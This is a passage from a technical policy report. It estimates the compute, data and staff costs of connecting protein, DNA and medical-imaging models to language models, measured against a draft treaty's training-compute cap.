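|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a million examples, language model frozen | 7 | $30 | formula |
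| One run of eight passes | 54 | $240 | formula; number of passes assumed |
| Twenty such runs | 1,080 | $4,900 | multiplier estimated from two reported projects |
| Three reinforcement-learning runs | 860 | $4,700 | time per run reported; number of runs assumed |
| Evaluation | 1,000 | $4,500 | GPU-hours reported by one project |
| **Sum of the last three items** | **2,940** | **$14,000** | estimate |

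The total would be about $65,000 if the supervised runs were slower than the formula predicts by the same factor as the LLaVA-1.5 run. Fesser and colleagues reported a budget for proteins that is similar to the lower estimate. They allowed up to 24 GPU-days for supervised training, 56 for reinforcement learning and 20 for evaluation, or 2,400 GPU-hours in total. Their language models were smaller, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and they didn't count exploratory runs.

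At 40% utilisation, 2,940 GPU-hours is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The whole project, including failed runs and testing, would use less than 0.5% of the compute that the MIRI draft treaty would allow for a single run.

### A complete image-language model as a benchmark

The worked example could produce a system that answers questions about one kind of data. A strong general image-language model takes much more training, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) documents the cost of building one unusually well. Its developers joined a trained image encoder to the language model Qwen3 through a two-layer projection. They first trained only the projection, on 558,000 captioned images, and then every part of the system, on 85 million captioned images. A third stage used 22 million instruction examples and another public collection. The 8-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a strong open model from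 Alibaba, on 18 of 27 tests.

The developers report a compute budget of $16,000. The middle stage took about 11,400 GPU-hours (3.7 days on 128 A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market). Assuming 40% utilisation, that is 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The same work would take about 3,600 GPU-hours on H100s, which at $4.50 an hour would also cost about $16,000.

Other developers have used more compute. *LinMU* (2026) puts training for NVILA, another image-language model, at 208 days on one H100, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens after being connected to images. That is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, over 30 times the compute of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's middle stage and 17% of the MIRI cap. All these developers started with a trained language model, so the differences come from how much more they trained it.

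The $16,000 also depends on work that other people paid for, including training Qwen3. Another model wrote the 85 million captions. The researchers who retrained LLaVA-1.5 report that a language model took 0.2 seconds to write a caption on one GPU. At that speed, 85 million captions would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, more than the middle stage would take on H100s. Later developers can avoid repeating this work. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) started from the finished 1.5 model and reused its captions and instructions unchanged.

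Cheaper alignment would make little difference to these totals. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) trained the projection on different fractions of the usual 558,000 captions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Between 10% and 20% of the captions gave most of the benefit. The paper also calculated a projection without captions. This method measures the average and main directions of variation of the image embeddings and of the language model's token vectors, then shifts, rotates and stretches the first set to match the second. After instruction tuning, systems built this way beat the standard method in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. These systems did worst on tests that require reading text in images.

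But alignment already takes little of the compute. It used 2.7 of the 71 GPU-hours in the LLaVA-1.5 run, so skipping it would save less than 4%. Matching averages may also work less well for a protein or weather model that has never trained on language, since the encoders that Gröger and colleagues used had learned from images paired with text.

A scientific retrofit can't simply copy LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, mainly because scientific data with descriptions is scarcer. The web has billions of photographs of things that an existing model can already describe. ProtChatGPT's training set contained 553,052 proteins with descriptions, which is about as many pairs as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 used to train its projection and less than 1% of the number used in its middle stage.

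### What paired examples cost

Some paired examples already exist because experts wrote them for other reasons, such as radiologists' reports on scans and database curators' summaries of what is known about a protein. The developer then pays for access, cleaning and, with medical records, removing details that identify patients. Preparing an open database might take an engineer one to four weeks. At $25,000 a month including overheads, or about $6,000 a week, that would cost $6,000 to $25,000. The cost is about the same for 100,000 entries as for a million. Hospital records could cost much more, mainly because of legal work and negotiation.

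Commissioning new expert descriptions is far more expensive. At ten minutes each and $100 an hour, 100,000 descriptions would cost about $1.7 million. Ordinary annotators are cheaper but can't do the same work. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 140,000 questions and answers about videos from people who refined a language model's draft answers. It discouraged questions that needed expert knowledge. If each pair took three minutes at $20 an hour, 100,000 pairs would cost $100,000.

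The second source is a database whose entries have labelled fields. A programmer writes a template such as "Where in the cell is this protein found?", and software fills in the answer from the matching field. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Enhanced Protein Instruction Tuning*, made over 10 million protein instructions this way, mainly from a curated database called Swiss-Prot, and used ChatGPT to help design the questions. Two weeks of an engineer's time would cost about $12,000. That is $120 per 100,000 examples when spread over 10 million, but a developer who needed only 100,000 would still pay nearly the full $12,000. Questions made from templates are repetitive, and users also ask about things that no field covers.

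A language model can also write the questions and answers from a description or a set of measurements, as GPT-4 did for LLaVA. The price depends mostly on how long the answers are and how carefully the developer checks them. At 0.2 seconds each, 100,000 short captions would take 5.6 GPU-hours and cost about $25. In *Fill the GAP* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter model took an estimated 274 GPU-hours to write 49,000 responses that included its reasoning, which is about 560 GPU-hours per 100,000 responses, or $2,500 at the H100 price. *Chimera* (2025) reports paying $8,000 to have Google's Gemini model annotate 60,000 diagrams and another $12,000 to check the annotations for consistency, a total of about $33,000 per 100,000 diagrams.

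| Source of 100,000 pairs | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing descriptions in an open database | $6,000 to $25,000, mostly fixed | estimate |
| New descriptions by experts | $1.7 million | estimate |
| New questions and answers by ordinary annotators | $100,000 | estimate |
| Templates filled from a database | $120 in a set of 10 million; about $12,000 if made alone | estimate |
| Short captions by a language model | $25 | reported speed, current GPU price |
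| Long answers by a large open language model | $2,500 | reported GPU-hours, current GPU price |
| Annotations by a commercial model, with checks | $33,000 | reported spending, scaled up |

Templates and language models produce text cheaply, but they don't produce new scientific facts. If a language model writes ten questions about one protein description, all ten depend on what the description's curator knew. For their DNA task, Fesser and colleagues used an existing dataset of 1,449 examples that link a genetic variant to a disease through a known biological pathway. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written an explanation for each example, averaging about 300 words. Writing more explanations would be easy, but finding more variants with known mechanisms requires laboratory and clinical research. A developer who wants a system to explain things biologists haven't yet worked out can't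 buy the training examples at any of these prices.

### Software, staff and evaluation

To train a connection, a developer needs the language model's parameters, because backpropagation has to run through them. Outsiders therefore have to use a language model with published parameters, since some companies only let customers send text to their models and read the replies. The developer of an exempt scientific model already has the scientific model. Another team could use only its embeddings, if the owner supplied them.

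Most of the software is free. Fesser and colleagues released code for connecting frozen DNA, RNA and protein models to language models, and Clark and colleagues announced the release of their code for images and video. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's LoRA results with Hugging Face's free software. An engineer adapting such code has to load the new encoder, convert the data and check that the two are compatible.

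A competent engineer could probably build a demonstration in one or two months for $25,000 to $50,000. A system that scientists could depend on might take four people six months and cost $600,000. These papers report nothing that confirms either estimate, and salaries at leading AI companies would raise both. But staff would probably cost more than computing even if the GPU bill reached $65,000. A cap on training compute wouldn't cover staff spending or payments to annotators.

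AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, should shorten the work, but there is little direct evidence of how much. *Lost in Reconstruction* is one of the few papers on building such systems to describe how its authors used AI assistants. The assistants wrote plotting scripts and the files that submit jobs to a computing cluster, and helped with formatting and proofreading. The authors say they did the experimental design and analysis themselves, and they don't estimate the time saved.

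The potential saving depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming takes half the staff time and agents make it three times as fast, total staff time falls by a third. If agents also choose the experiments, diagnose failed runs and prepare the data, the $600,000 estimate could be several times too high. Agents would not shorten the time hospitals take to grant access to their records or the time GPUs take to train the models.

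Experts will also have to check the answers unless an automatic test can do so reliably. Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers, and acknowledge that they couldn't fully distinguish real biological reasoning from shortcuts that gave the right result. Paying specialists $100 an hour to spend ten minutes examining each of 1,000 full explanations would cost about $17,000, more than the lower estimate for all the project's computing.

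## What has it cost to connect protein and DNA models to language?

Most of the teams described here connected a protein or DNA model to a language model in two weeks or less, using one to four GPUs. Based on the training times they report, none of them used more than 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what the MIRI draft treaty would allow for a single training run. A few larger projects have trained on hundreds of millions of examples and probably used around 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5% of the treaty's limit. The systems that used less compute can describe a protein or pick a gene from a short list, but they usually do worse on proteins and diseases unlike the ones they trained on.

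The FLOP figures below that are converted from GPU-hours again assume 40% utilisation, so one hour on an H100 counts as 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Small teams often achieve much lower utilisation, so the conversion probably overstates the compute they used. Estimates based on the number of examples use the 4ND and 6ND formulas instead.

### The first protein chat systems

Wang and colleagues trained ProtChatGPT on two H100s. They spent three days, or 144 GPU-hours, on alignment, training the query transformer and a few small layers that combine information about a protein's sequence and structure. Instruction tuning took another 2.5 days when they trained all 13 billion parameters of the language model Vicuna-13B. The two stages total 264 GPU-hours, or 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and would cost about $1,200 at $4.50 per GPU-hour.

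An 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3 took about one day of instruction tuning with LoRA, which used 48 GPU-hours and cost a little over $200. The alignment stage doesn't involve the language model, so a developer could presumably align the protein encoders once and reuse them with several language models.

The paper says that alignment ran for 20,000 epochs, but this can't be right. With 553,052 proteins, it would mean processing over 40,000 examples a second for three days. If the number refers to training steps of 64 examples each, training went through each protein two or three times, which is much more plausible.

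Wang and colleagues tested the descriptions on 1,000 proteins held out of training. One of their scores, SPICE, measures how many of the facts in a generated description match those in a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. ProtChatGPT scored 0.321 with Vicuna frozen. Training Vicuna raised the score to 0.377 with LoRA and 0.416 with full fine-tuning. The Llama version scored 0.391 with LoRA.

On a separate set of questions about proteins, the Llama version gave exactly the expected answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 15.5% for an earlier system that used only protein structures. However, Wang and colleagues warn that ProtChatGPT's success on difficult cases depends heavily on similar examples in its training data. For an unknown protein, it may write a description that sounds right but has no scientific support.

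Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a simpler connection in *ProteinGPT*. They froze two encoders, one for a protein's sequence (3 billion parameters) and one for its structure (142 million), and connected both to a language model through linear projection layers. Their dataset pairs each of 132,092 proteins with the abstract of a published paper about it. GPT-4o, a later model than the OpenAI one that wrote LLaVA's questions, turned the abstracts into questions and answers. This gave about 3.7 million training examples, or 35 for each of the 105,673 proteins used in training.

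Training used two H100s and two A100s, and reportedly took about a week for alignment and 60 hours for instruction tuning. That is 912 GPU-hours, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP after allowing for the slower A100s, and would cost at most $4,100 if all four GPUs were billed at the H100 price.

These times are hard to reconcile with the amount of training the paper describes. Alignment made ten passes over the training proteins, at 2.3 GPU-seconds per example. For instruction tuning to make ten passes over 3.7 million questions in 60 hours, it would have to take only 0.023 GPU-seconds per example, a hundred times faster, even though both stages run every example through the same language model. Instruction tuning probably covered only part of the data. Ten full passes at the alignment stage's speed would have taken about 23,500 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, still under 2% of the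 MIRI cap.

Xiao and colleagues tested ProteinGPT on 160 proteins from outside its training set. The versions based on Llama 3 and Mistral, another open language model, correctly answered about 80% of questions with one-word answers, as judged by GPT-4o. Many of these questions, such as how many polymers a protein's database entry contains, are easy to mark but don't require much biology. Alignment alone raised one measure of similarity to the correct answers only from 0.572 to 0.582 for the Vicuna version, so most of the improvement came from the 60 hours of instruction tuning.

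### Larger datasets and smaller connections

Wu and colleagues tried to improve on these systems with more varied questions. Their system, SEPIT, uses a 650-million-parameter encoder and adds a module that takes in the protein's 3D shape when it is known. A linear layer connects the encoder to TinyLlama, a language model with only 1.1 billion parameters.

SEPIT's training has three stages. The first trains the new structure module by having it correct noise added to amino acid positions and by contrastive training with text. The second trains the whole system to write short protein descriptions. In the third, the developers copy some of the language model's layers to make several "experts" and train a small network to choose which of them processes each token. This gives the model more parameters without increasing the number it uses for each token.

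The main dataset has 5.47 million examples. (The total of over 10 million mentioned earlier seems to include a supplementary set.) If the average example has 500 tokens, one pass takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP with TinyLlama and 1.3 × 10^20 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At 40% utilisation, that is 21 H100-hours for TinyLlama and 92 for Llama 2. These estimates cover only the final stage and assume an efficient run, so the total compute would be higher.

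The smaller version answered 79.7% of closed questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the version with Llama 2, so developers of a narrow question-answering system may gain little from a bigger language model. Wu and colleagues also tested the smaller version on unfamiliar data, using proteins with less than 40% sequence similarity. Its score for overlap with reference answers fell from 71.1 to 54.3.

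More data didn't necessarily help either. Wu and colleagues added 5.25 million examples from TrEMBL, a database that software annotates without a human check. This doubled the GPU cost and made the results slightly worse. They attribute this to noise from low-quality descriptions, and say that quality matters more than quantity for this task.

Shu and colleagues used the kind of training that takes the least compute. Their projection layers come after both frozen models, so backpropagation doesn't have to pass through either model, and training can run entirely on stored embeddings.

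The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would need 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP to process 100,000 descriptions of 200 tokens each, which would take about two hours on an H100. Training the projections adds almost no compute. But to get written descriptions instead of similarity scores, Shu and colleagues had to put the projection inside a language model and train it further, which again requires compute for backpropagation.

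They also found two ways to improve the match, both adding to the cost. One was to retrain a protein model to produce longer embeddings, using 15,170 proteins with labelled functions. The other was to fine-tune the language model on descriptions of proteins. The match improved steadily as embeddings grew from 64 numbers to 3,072, and fine-tuning helped with every protein model they tried.

### Biological reasoning systems in 2026

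Fesser and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence, from more than 100 training runs on DNA, RNA and proteins. For DNA they used the smallest version of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life. For RNA they used TranscriptFormer, which represents gene activity in single cells, and for proteins the smallest version of ESM3. Each time, they trained a linear projection and LoRA matrices in a language model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

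Every run fitted on one GPU. Supervised training on proteins could take up to three days, and reinforcement learning up to seven. At 40% utilisation, that is at most 1 × 10^20 FLOP for the supervised training and 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP for the reinforcement learning. DNA and RNA runs could take up to seven days each.

These are time limits, not measured times, and some runs must have taken far less time. For example, the team sometimes trained the language model on 200,000 ordinary web documents about biology before the biological training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 6ND formula puts this step at no more than 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take 3.5 hours at 40% utilisation. The limit was three days.

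Supervised training on DNA took even less compute. Each of the 1,449 examples has at most about 5,000 tokens of DNA and text, so four passes with the larger language model would take no more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP, about one two-millionth of the MIRI cap. An H100 could do this in 20 minutes, or overnight if it ran at a twentieth of that speed.

For the DNA questions, the model gets a normal and a mutated sequence and the names of the genes in a biological pathway, and must identify the disease the mutation contributes to. For the RNA questions, it must choose which of five genes would make the best drug target for a certain disease and cell type. For proteins, it must list functions using terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. The protein score is an F-score, which is high only if the list includes most of the correct terms and few wrong ones.

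Fesser and colleagues divided each test into familiar and unfamiliar data. In the unfamiliar data, the DNA questions involved pathways absent from training, the RNA questions involved the liver cancer hepatoblastoma, and the protein questions involved two new species. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter language model, with the score on familiar data first.

| Task | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
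|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, accuracy | 59% / 58% | 89% / 76% | 95% / 84% |
| RNA, accuracy | 23% / 20% | 90% / 63% | 91% / 75% |
| Protein, F-score | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.93 / 0.96 |

Supervised training made the systems much better on familiar data but left a large gap on unfamiliar data. Extra passes usually widened it. With the smaller language model, accuracy on unfamiliar DNA pathways fell from 73.6% after four passes to 68.7% after 32. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, and worked best after a little supervised training. When the team allowed the smaller DNA system eight passes in total, three supervised passes followed by five of reinforcement learning gave 78.1% on unfamiliar pathways. Eight supervised passes gave 71.3%, and eight of reinforcement learning gave 61.8%. (The totals aren't equal in compute, because a pass of reinforcement learning takes more.)

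On the RNA task, reinforcement learning also worked with much smaller LoRA corrections. A narrow side of 16 was enough, while supervised training did best with 256. Training on general biology text first raised accuracy on the unfamiliar disease from 74.4% to 76.5% with the larger language model and from 69.2% to 75.4% with the smaller one. The paper reports bigger gains for DNA, but its scores for the same DNA systems differ between tables, so the size of those gains is uncertain.

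Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may have little to do with biology. After supervised training, the smaller RNA system got 54.7% of unfamiliar questions right, but only 79.1% of its responses contained a final answer that the scoring program could read. About 69% of those readable answers were correct. After reinforcement learning, every answer checked was readable, and the best overall accuracy was 68.9%. A system that had only learned to finish its answers properly would be expected to score about the same. But the unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, in which case the system learned more than that.

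There is even more reason to be cautious about the protein scores. A jump from 0.37 to 0.93 is very large, and it is odd for the system to do better on new species than on familiar ones. The example prompt from Fesser and colleagues gives the model a list of "initial GO term speculations", which are guesses at the same kind of terms it has to produce. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the correct list, so it may have learned to copy good guesses. Fesser and colleagues also note that the larger language model tended to keep reasoning without giving a final answer when it always chose the most likely token. They avoided this setting, but some of the low scores before reinforcement learning might still come from unfinished answers.

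Fesser and colleagues got a similarly odd result when they held out certain cell types instead of a disease. After reinforcement learning, the smaller RNA system scored 95.1% on unfamiliar cells but only 73.3% on familiar ones. With 102 questions about unfamiliar cells and 75 about familiar ones, chance accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Held-out data apparently isn't always difficult, so a high score on it isn't enough to show that a system can work out new biology.

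### The reported costs together

The next table compares the projects. Results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Models connected | Parts trained | Training examples | GPU-hours | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtChatGPT, full fine-tuning | three protein encoders, Vicuna-13B | query transformer, connection, language model | 553,052 descriptions; about 1.4 million questions | 264 | 3.8 × 10^20 | SPICE 0.416 |
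| ProtChatGPT, LoRA | same encoders, Llama 3 (8B) | query transformer, connection, LoRA | same | 192, counting the same alignment | 2.7 × 10^20 | SPICE 0.391 |
| ProteinGPT | two protein encoders, Llama 3 or Mistral | connection, then instruction tuning | 105,673 proteins; 3.7 million questions | 912 | 7 × 10^20 | about 80% on one-word questions |
| SEPIT, small | ESM-2 (650M), TinyLlama | structure module, connection, language model | 5.47 million | 21 (estimate, one pass) | 3 × 10^19 | 79.7% on closed questions |
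| SEPIT, large | ESM-2 (650M), Llama 2 (7B) | same | 5.47 million | 92 (estimate, one pass) | 1.3 × 10^20 | 80.0% on closed questions |
| Matching system of Shu and colleagues | structure model, Llama 3.1 (70B) | projection layers | 100,000 (assumed) | 2 (estimate) | 2.8 × 10^18 | similarity 0.39 out of 1 |
| DNA system of Fesser and colleagues | Evo 2 (1B), Qwen3 (4B) | projection, LoRA | up to 1,449 | up to 336 | up to 4.8 × 10^20 | 95% familiar, 84% unfamiliar |
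| Protein system of Fesser and colleagues | ESM3 (1.4B), Qwen3 (4B) | projection, LoRA | up to 20,000 | up to 240 | up to 3.4 × 10^20 | F-score 0.93 familiar, 0.96 unfamiliar |

Each row in the table covers one finished system. Including failed runs and rejected designs would multiply the totals, perhaps by 10 or 20, as in the projects discussed earlier. Twenty times the largest figure in the table is 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.4% of the cap. A cap usually applies to each training run separately, so failed runs might not count towards it.

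### What the expensive projects spent

Evolla, developed mainly at Westlake University in China, is far larger than any of these systems. It has 80 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 546 million questions and answers about proteins, containing about 150 billion words or parts of words. AI systems generated this text because human experts have described only a small fraction of known proteins.

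One training pass of an 80-billion-parameter model over 150 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the 4ND formula or 7.2 × 10^22 by the 6ND formula, depending on how much of the model is trained. That is 34,000 to 51,000 H100-hours, or $150,000 to $230,000 at current rental prices, excluding the cost of generating the text. The compute is about 70 to 100 times that reported for ProteinGPT.

A government could therefore restrict a project like Evolla by setting a much lower cap, such as 10^22 FLOP, but systems like ProtChatGPT would still fall under it. A cap that low would also restrict a great deal of ordinary machine learning. A useful interface might also need less compute than Evolla did. Its developers wanted a system that could answer questions about almost every kind of protein, whereas a developer interested only in a certain family of enzymes could use far fewer examples.

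### Designing proteins from a written request

All the systems above add language output. ProteinDT, an early protein generator that follows written descriptions, adds language input. Its developers used 441,000 pairs of proteins and descriptions from the same curated database as much of SEPIT's data. They first trained a pair of encoders contrastively, then a network that converts the embedding of a new description into a likely protein embedding, and another that turns the protein embedding into an amino-acid sequence.

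The developers report over 90% accuracy at generating proteins from text, meaning how often a matching model picks the description used to generate a sequence from among a small number of alternatives. This doesn't show that the protein would fold or do what the description says. Testing that requires making the protein in a laboratory.

The matching model also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested ProteinCLAP, the contrastively trained part of ProteinDT, on real proteins from another database, and it found the right description for 39.0% of them. Their own query transformer found it for 60.4%. The test was harder than choosing from a short list, but the result suggests that the matching model could rate a generated protein as a match even if it lacks the intended function.

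Adding this kind of input to a large generator would take more compute than adding output. One pass of 441,000 proteins, each 300 amino acids long, through a frozen generator of 98 billion parameters would take about 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 36 H100-hours. That is also a small amount, but the estimate assumes that a dataset the size of ProteinDT's would be enough to control a much larger model.

Some developers have used far more data. Pinal, another protein generator from Westlake University, has 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.7 billion pairs of proteins and text. It first turns the request into a protein structure, then finds a sequence that fits both. If an average protein has 300 amino acids, one pass through the training data would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the same as Evolla. Pinal's developers trained the generator on proteins and text together, so most of this compute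 went into building the generator rather than adding language to an existing model. The figure is better treated as an upper estimate of the compute that language input might require.

### Compared with training the biological model

Two biological models are already large enough to need the exemption. ESM3's stated training compute, which probably refers to its largest version, is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the MIRI cap. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. By the 6ND formula, its training compute is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over twice the cap.

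The protein system that Fesser and colleagues built used at most 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute behind the largest ESM3. Their DNA system used at most 0.02% of the compute behind the largest Evo 2. Both systems, however, used the smallest version of the biological model. The smallest ESM3 took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train by the earlier estimate, so the language interface could have used up to 5% as much compute as the original training.

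Attaching the largest versions of the protein and DNA models wouldn't raise these costs much. Processing 20,000 proteins of 300 amino acids with the 98-billion-parameter ESM3 would take 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, under an hour on an H100. Processing the DNA sequences in Fesser and colleagues' dataset with the largest Evo 2 would take even less compute. Bigger models produce longer embeddings, so the projection would need more parameters, but it would remain tiny compared with the language model.

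A retrofit on Evolla's scale would take more compute, 4% to 7% of what was used for the largest ESM3. A developer who had already paid for the biological model could probably afford that too. These percentages exclude the training of the language model. All these teams except Pinal's and ProteinDT's started with a finished chat or reasoning model from somebody else.

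## What has it cost to connect medical and scientific imaging models to language?

Many image encoders, like the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, were trained on images paired with text, which makes them easier to connect to a language model. Encoders trained only on images therefore give better evidence of what a retrofit costs.

Teams have connected image-only encoders to text using between 5 and about 2,400 A100 GPU-hours. The longest run used about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the MIRI cap. Training a system that drafts X-ray reports probably costs between $100 and $1,000 in compute per run, and expert labour costs far more.

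### Adding text to an image-only encoder

Meta trained the image encoder DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions, to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image and to give matching embeddings to different crops of the same image. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) froze a version of this encoder, added two new layers on top, and trained those layers and a new text encoder contrastively on images with captions.

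The captions came from a pool of 2.3 billion image-text pairs collected from the web. Training processed about 3.2 billion pairs, counting repeats, and took 19 hours on 128 A100s. That is 2,432 GPU-hours, or 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The same work on H100s would cost about $3,500 today.

The finished system correctly labelled 81.4% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, given only the category names. Jose and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch on the same data. It reached 73% with the same compute as the retrofit, and needed 110 hours on the same hardware to reach 79.0%. Starting from a finished encoder therefore gave a better classifier and saved more than four-fifths of the compute, not counting DINOv2's own training, which was complete before the retrofit began. *DINOv3* (2025) follows the same method with a newer encoder.

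The retrofit was worse at finding the picture that matches a whole sentence. It ranked the right picture first 45.4% of the time, compared with 51.1% for SigLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together. Jose and colleagues think freezing the image encoder limited the text encoder. Like other contrastively trained systems, the retrofit also can't write sentences.

Other teams have used much less compute. *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (2024) reports taking about five hours on one A100 to connect image and text models that had been trained separately. That would cost less than $10. It used roughly 24 million image-text pairs, about 6% as many as CLIP. Running that many images once through an encoder with 300 million parameters would take about eight hours, so the five hours probably cover only training on stored embeddings. *Better Language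 Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) trained only a linear projection between frozen models, for at most 3,500 steps. Language models that generate text matched DINOv2's embeddings better than older models that only encode text, so this kind of connection may improve as language models do.

Costs were already low in 2022, when *Curriculum Learning for Data-Efficient Vision-Language Alignment* reported a system that trained for six days on one V100, a GPU two generations older than the H100, with 2.84 million image-text pairs. The original CLIP took 12 days on 256 V100s and used 400 million pairs. The 2022 system is an imperfect example, though, because its image encoder was an object detector.

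Accuracy after text training depends heavily on the choice of image-only encoder. Jose and colleagues gave several encoders the same text training, and accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 78.8% with DINOv2 down to 52.3% with MAE, an encoder of the same size that learned by filling in missing pixels. Scientific models may have the same problem, because many of them, including ESM3, also learn by filling in missing data. DINOv2 and MAE learned from different images as well, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. But *Assessing and Learning Alignment* also found that the training method affects how well an encoder aligns with text, and that having similar images close together in the embedding space matters more than whether a simple classifier can separate the categories.

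Some evidence also suggests that it helps to start with an image encoder already trained with text. *OneLLM* (2023), which connects many types of data to a language model through one shared encoder, normally uses a frozen CLIP. Replacing it with a frozen DINOv2 lowered all four reported test scores, by 0.6 to 11.2 points. *OneLLM* attributes the drop to the system having to learn the relation between images and language from scratch.

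### Chest X-ray reports from an encoder that never saw one

An encoder trained without text did better on chest X-rays than encoders trained with text. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the encoder, RAD-DINO, by further training a small DINOv2 model on 838,000 chest X-rays, with no reports. They then froze RAD-DINO, attached it to the language model Vicuna-7B through a two-layer network, and trained the network and Vicuna on 146,909 X-rays with reports. Given an X-ray, the system writes the "findings" section of a report, where a radiologist describes what is and isn't visible.

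A program tested accuracy by checking which of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, each generated report mentioned and comparing them with the real report. The system's F-score, averaged over the findings, was 31.9 out of 100. BioViL-T, the best encoder trained on X-rays with reports, scored 28.4 with the same language model. CLIP scored 25.3 and the original DINOv2 scored 18.6. A general image encoder with no text or medical training therefore performed poorly, but training it further on medical images was enough to fix that.

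BioViL-T had learned from fewer X-rays, so Pérez-García and colleagues trained another RAD-DINO using only the same hospital's images. It still scored 31.5. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because RAD-DINO gives the language model 1,369 vectors per image and BioViL-T gives it 196.

Pérez-García and colleagues argue that training on text can make an image encoder worse, because reports leave out much of what a scan contains, such as the patient's sex or age, which radiologists rarely write down. A simple classifier could tell a patient's sex 99.6% of the time from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, which trained only on images, compared with 86.0% for a biomedical encoder trained on captions. A scientific model never trained on language may therefore give a language model information that a text-trained encoder would have dropped.

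The connection takes very little compute. *MAIRA-1* (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023) used the same encoder and much the same data, and trained for three passes over 146,909 examples of 1,500 tokens each. That takes 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 20 hours on an H100, which would cost $90. It also skipped the separate alignment stage that LLaVA uses, and trained the connection and the language model together from the start.

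MAIRA-2, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) built at Microsoft, is a larger version of the same design. They trained it on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, using 16 A100s. It can take a side view, the patient's previous X-ray and the previous report as well as the current X-ray, and it can draw boxes on the image to show where each finding is. If the average example has 3,000 tokens, the three passes through the training data took about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 140 H100-hours, which would cost about $600.

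A radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports and accepted 123 of the 135 sentences without changes. Six reports needed no correction. Most of the errors were omissions, two of them clinically significant, and the radiologist compared the system to a junior or mid-level trainee whose reports still need checking. In an automatic test on X-rays from a Boston hospital, the original radiologists' reports supported only 52.9% of the system's sentences. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 20 reports came from another collection, on which MAIRA-2 scored above 70% in the automatic test. That test also counts a true statement as wrong if the original report didn't include it.

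Other developers have used image-only encoders too. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) describes two entries in a report-writing competition that joined DINOv2-style X-ray encoders to language models, one of which used LLaVA's existing framework.

None of these encoders would need an output-modality exemption. RAD-DINO has 87 million parameters and the largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion, far fewer than the biggest protein and DNA models. Connecting a much larger imaging model would still take little compute. An encoder a thousand times the size of RAD-DINO could process all 146,909 X-rays in about 25 H100-hours.

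### ELIXR and its frozen language model

ELIXR comes closer to a retrofit of an existing scientific model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), at Google, took a chest X-ray encoder they had already built and published and connected it to PaLM 2-S, one of the company's language models.

In the first stage, Xu and colleagues trained the encoder contrastively against radiology reports, using up to 894,000 X-rays from India and the United States. This took about 80,000 steps of 64 pairs each on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. They apparently let the encoder's parameters change during this stage, so the original model probably didn't stay intact. In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a query transformer with 32 queries, as in BLIP-2, on X-rays from the Boston hospital. The language model stayed frozen throughout. They don't give the total training time.

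The second stage also shows that a developer can train a connection to a language model without having the model's parameters. Copies of PaLM 2-S ran on separate servers, which received the query transformer's output and sent back gradients, the numbers used to adjust the query transformer. A company could offer outsiders the same service without giving them the parameters, so a rule that only stopped companies from publishing their language models would not prevent this kind of retrofit.

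After the first stage, ELIXR could detect five common findings from their names about as accurately as classifiers built on the original encoder with 224,000 labelled X-rays. CheXzero, an earlier system that also learned from reports, did better than ELIXR on those five findings and slightly worse on a longer list of 13.

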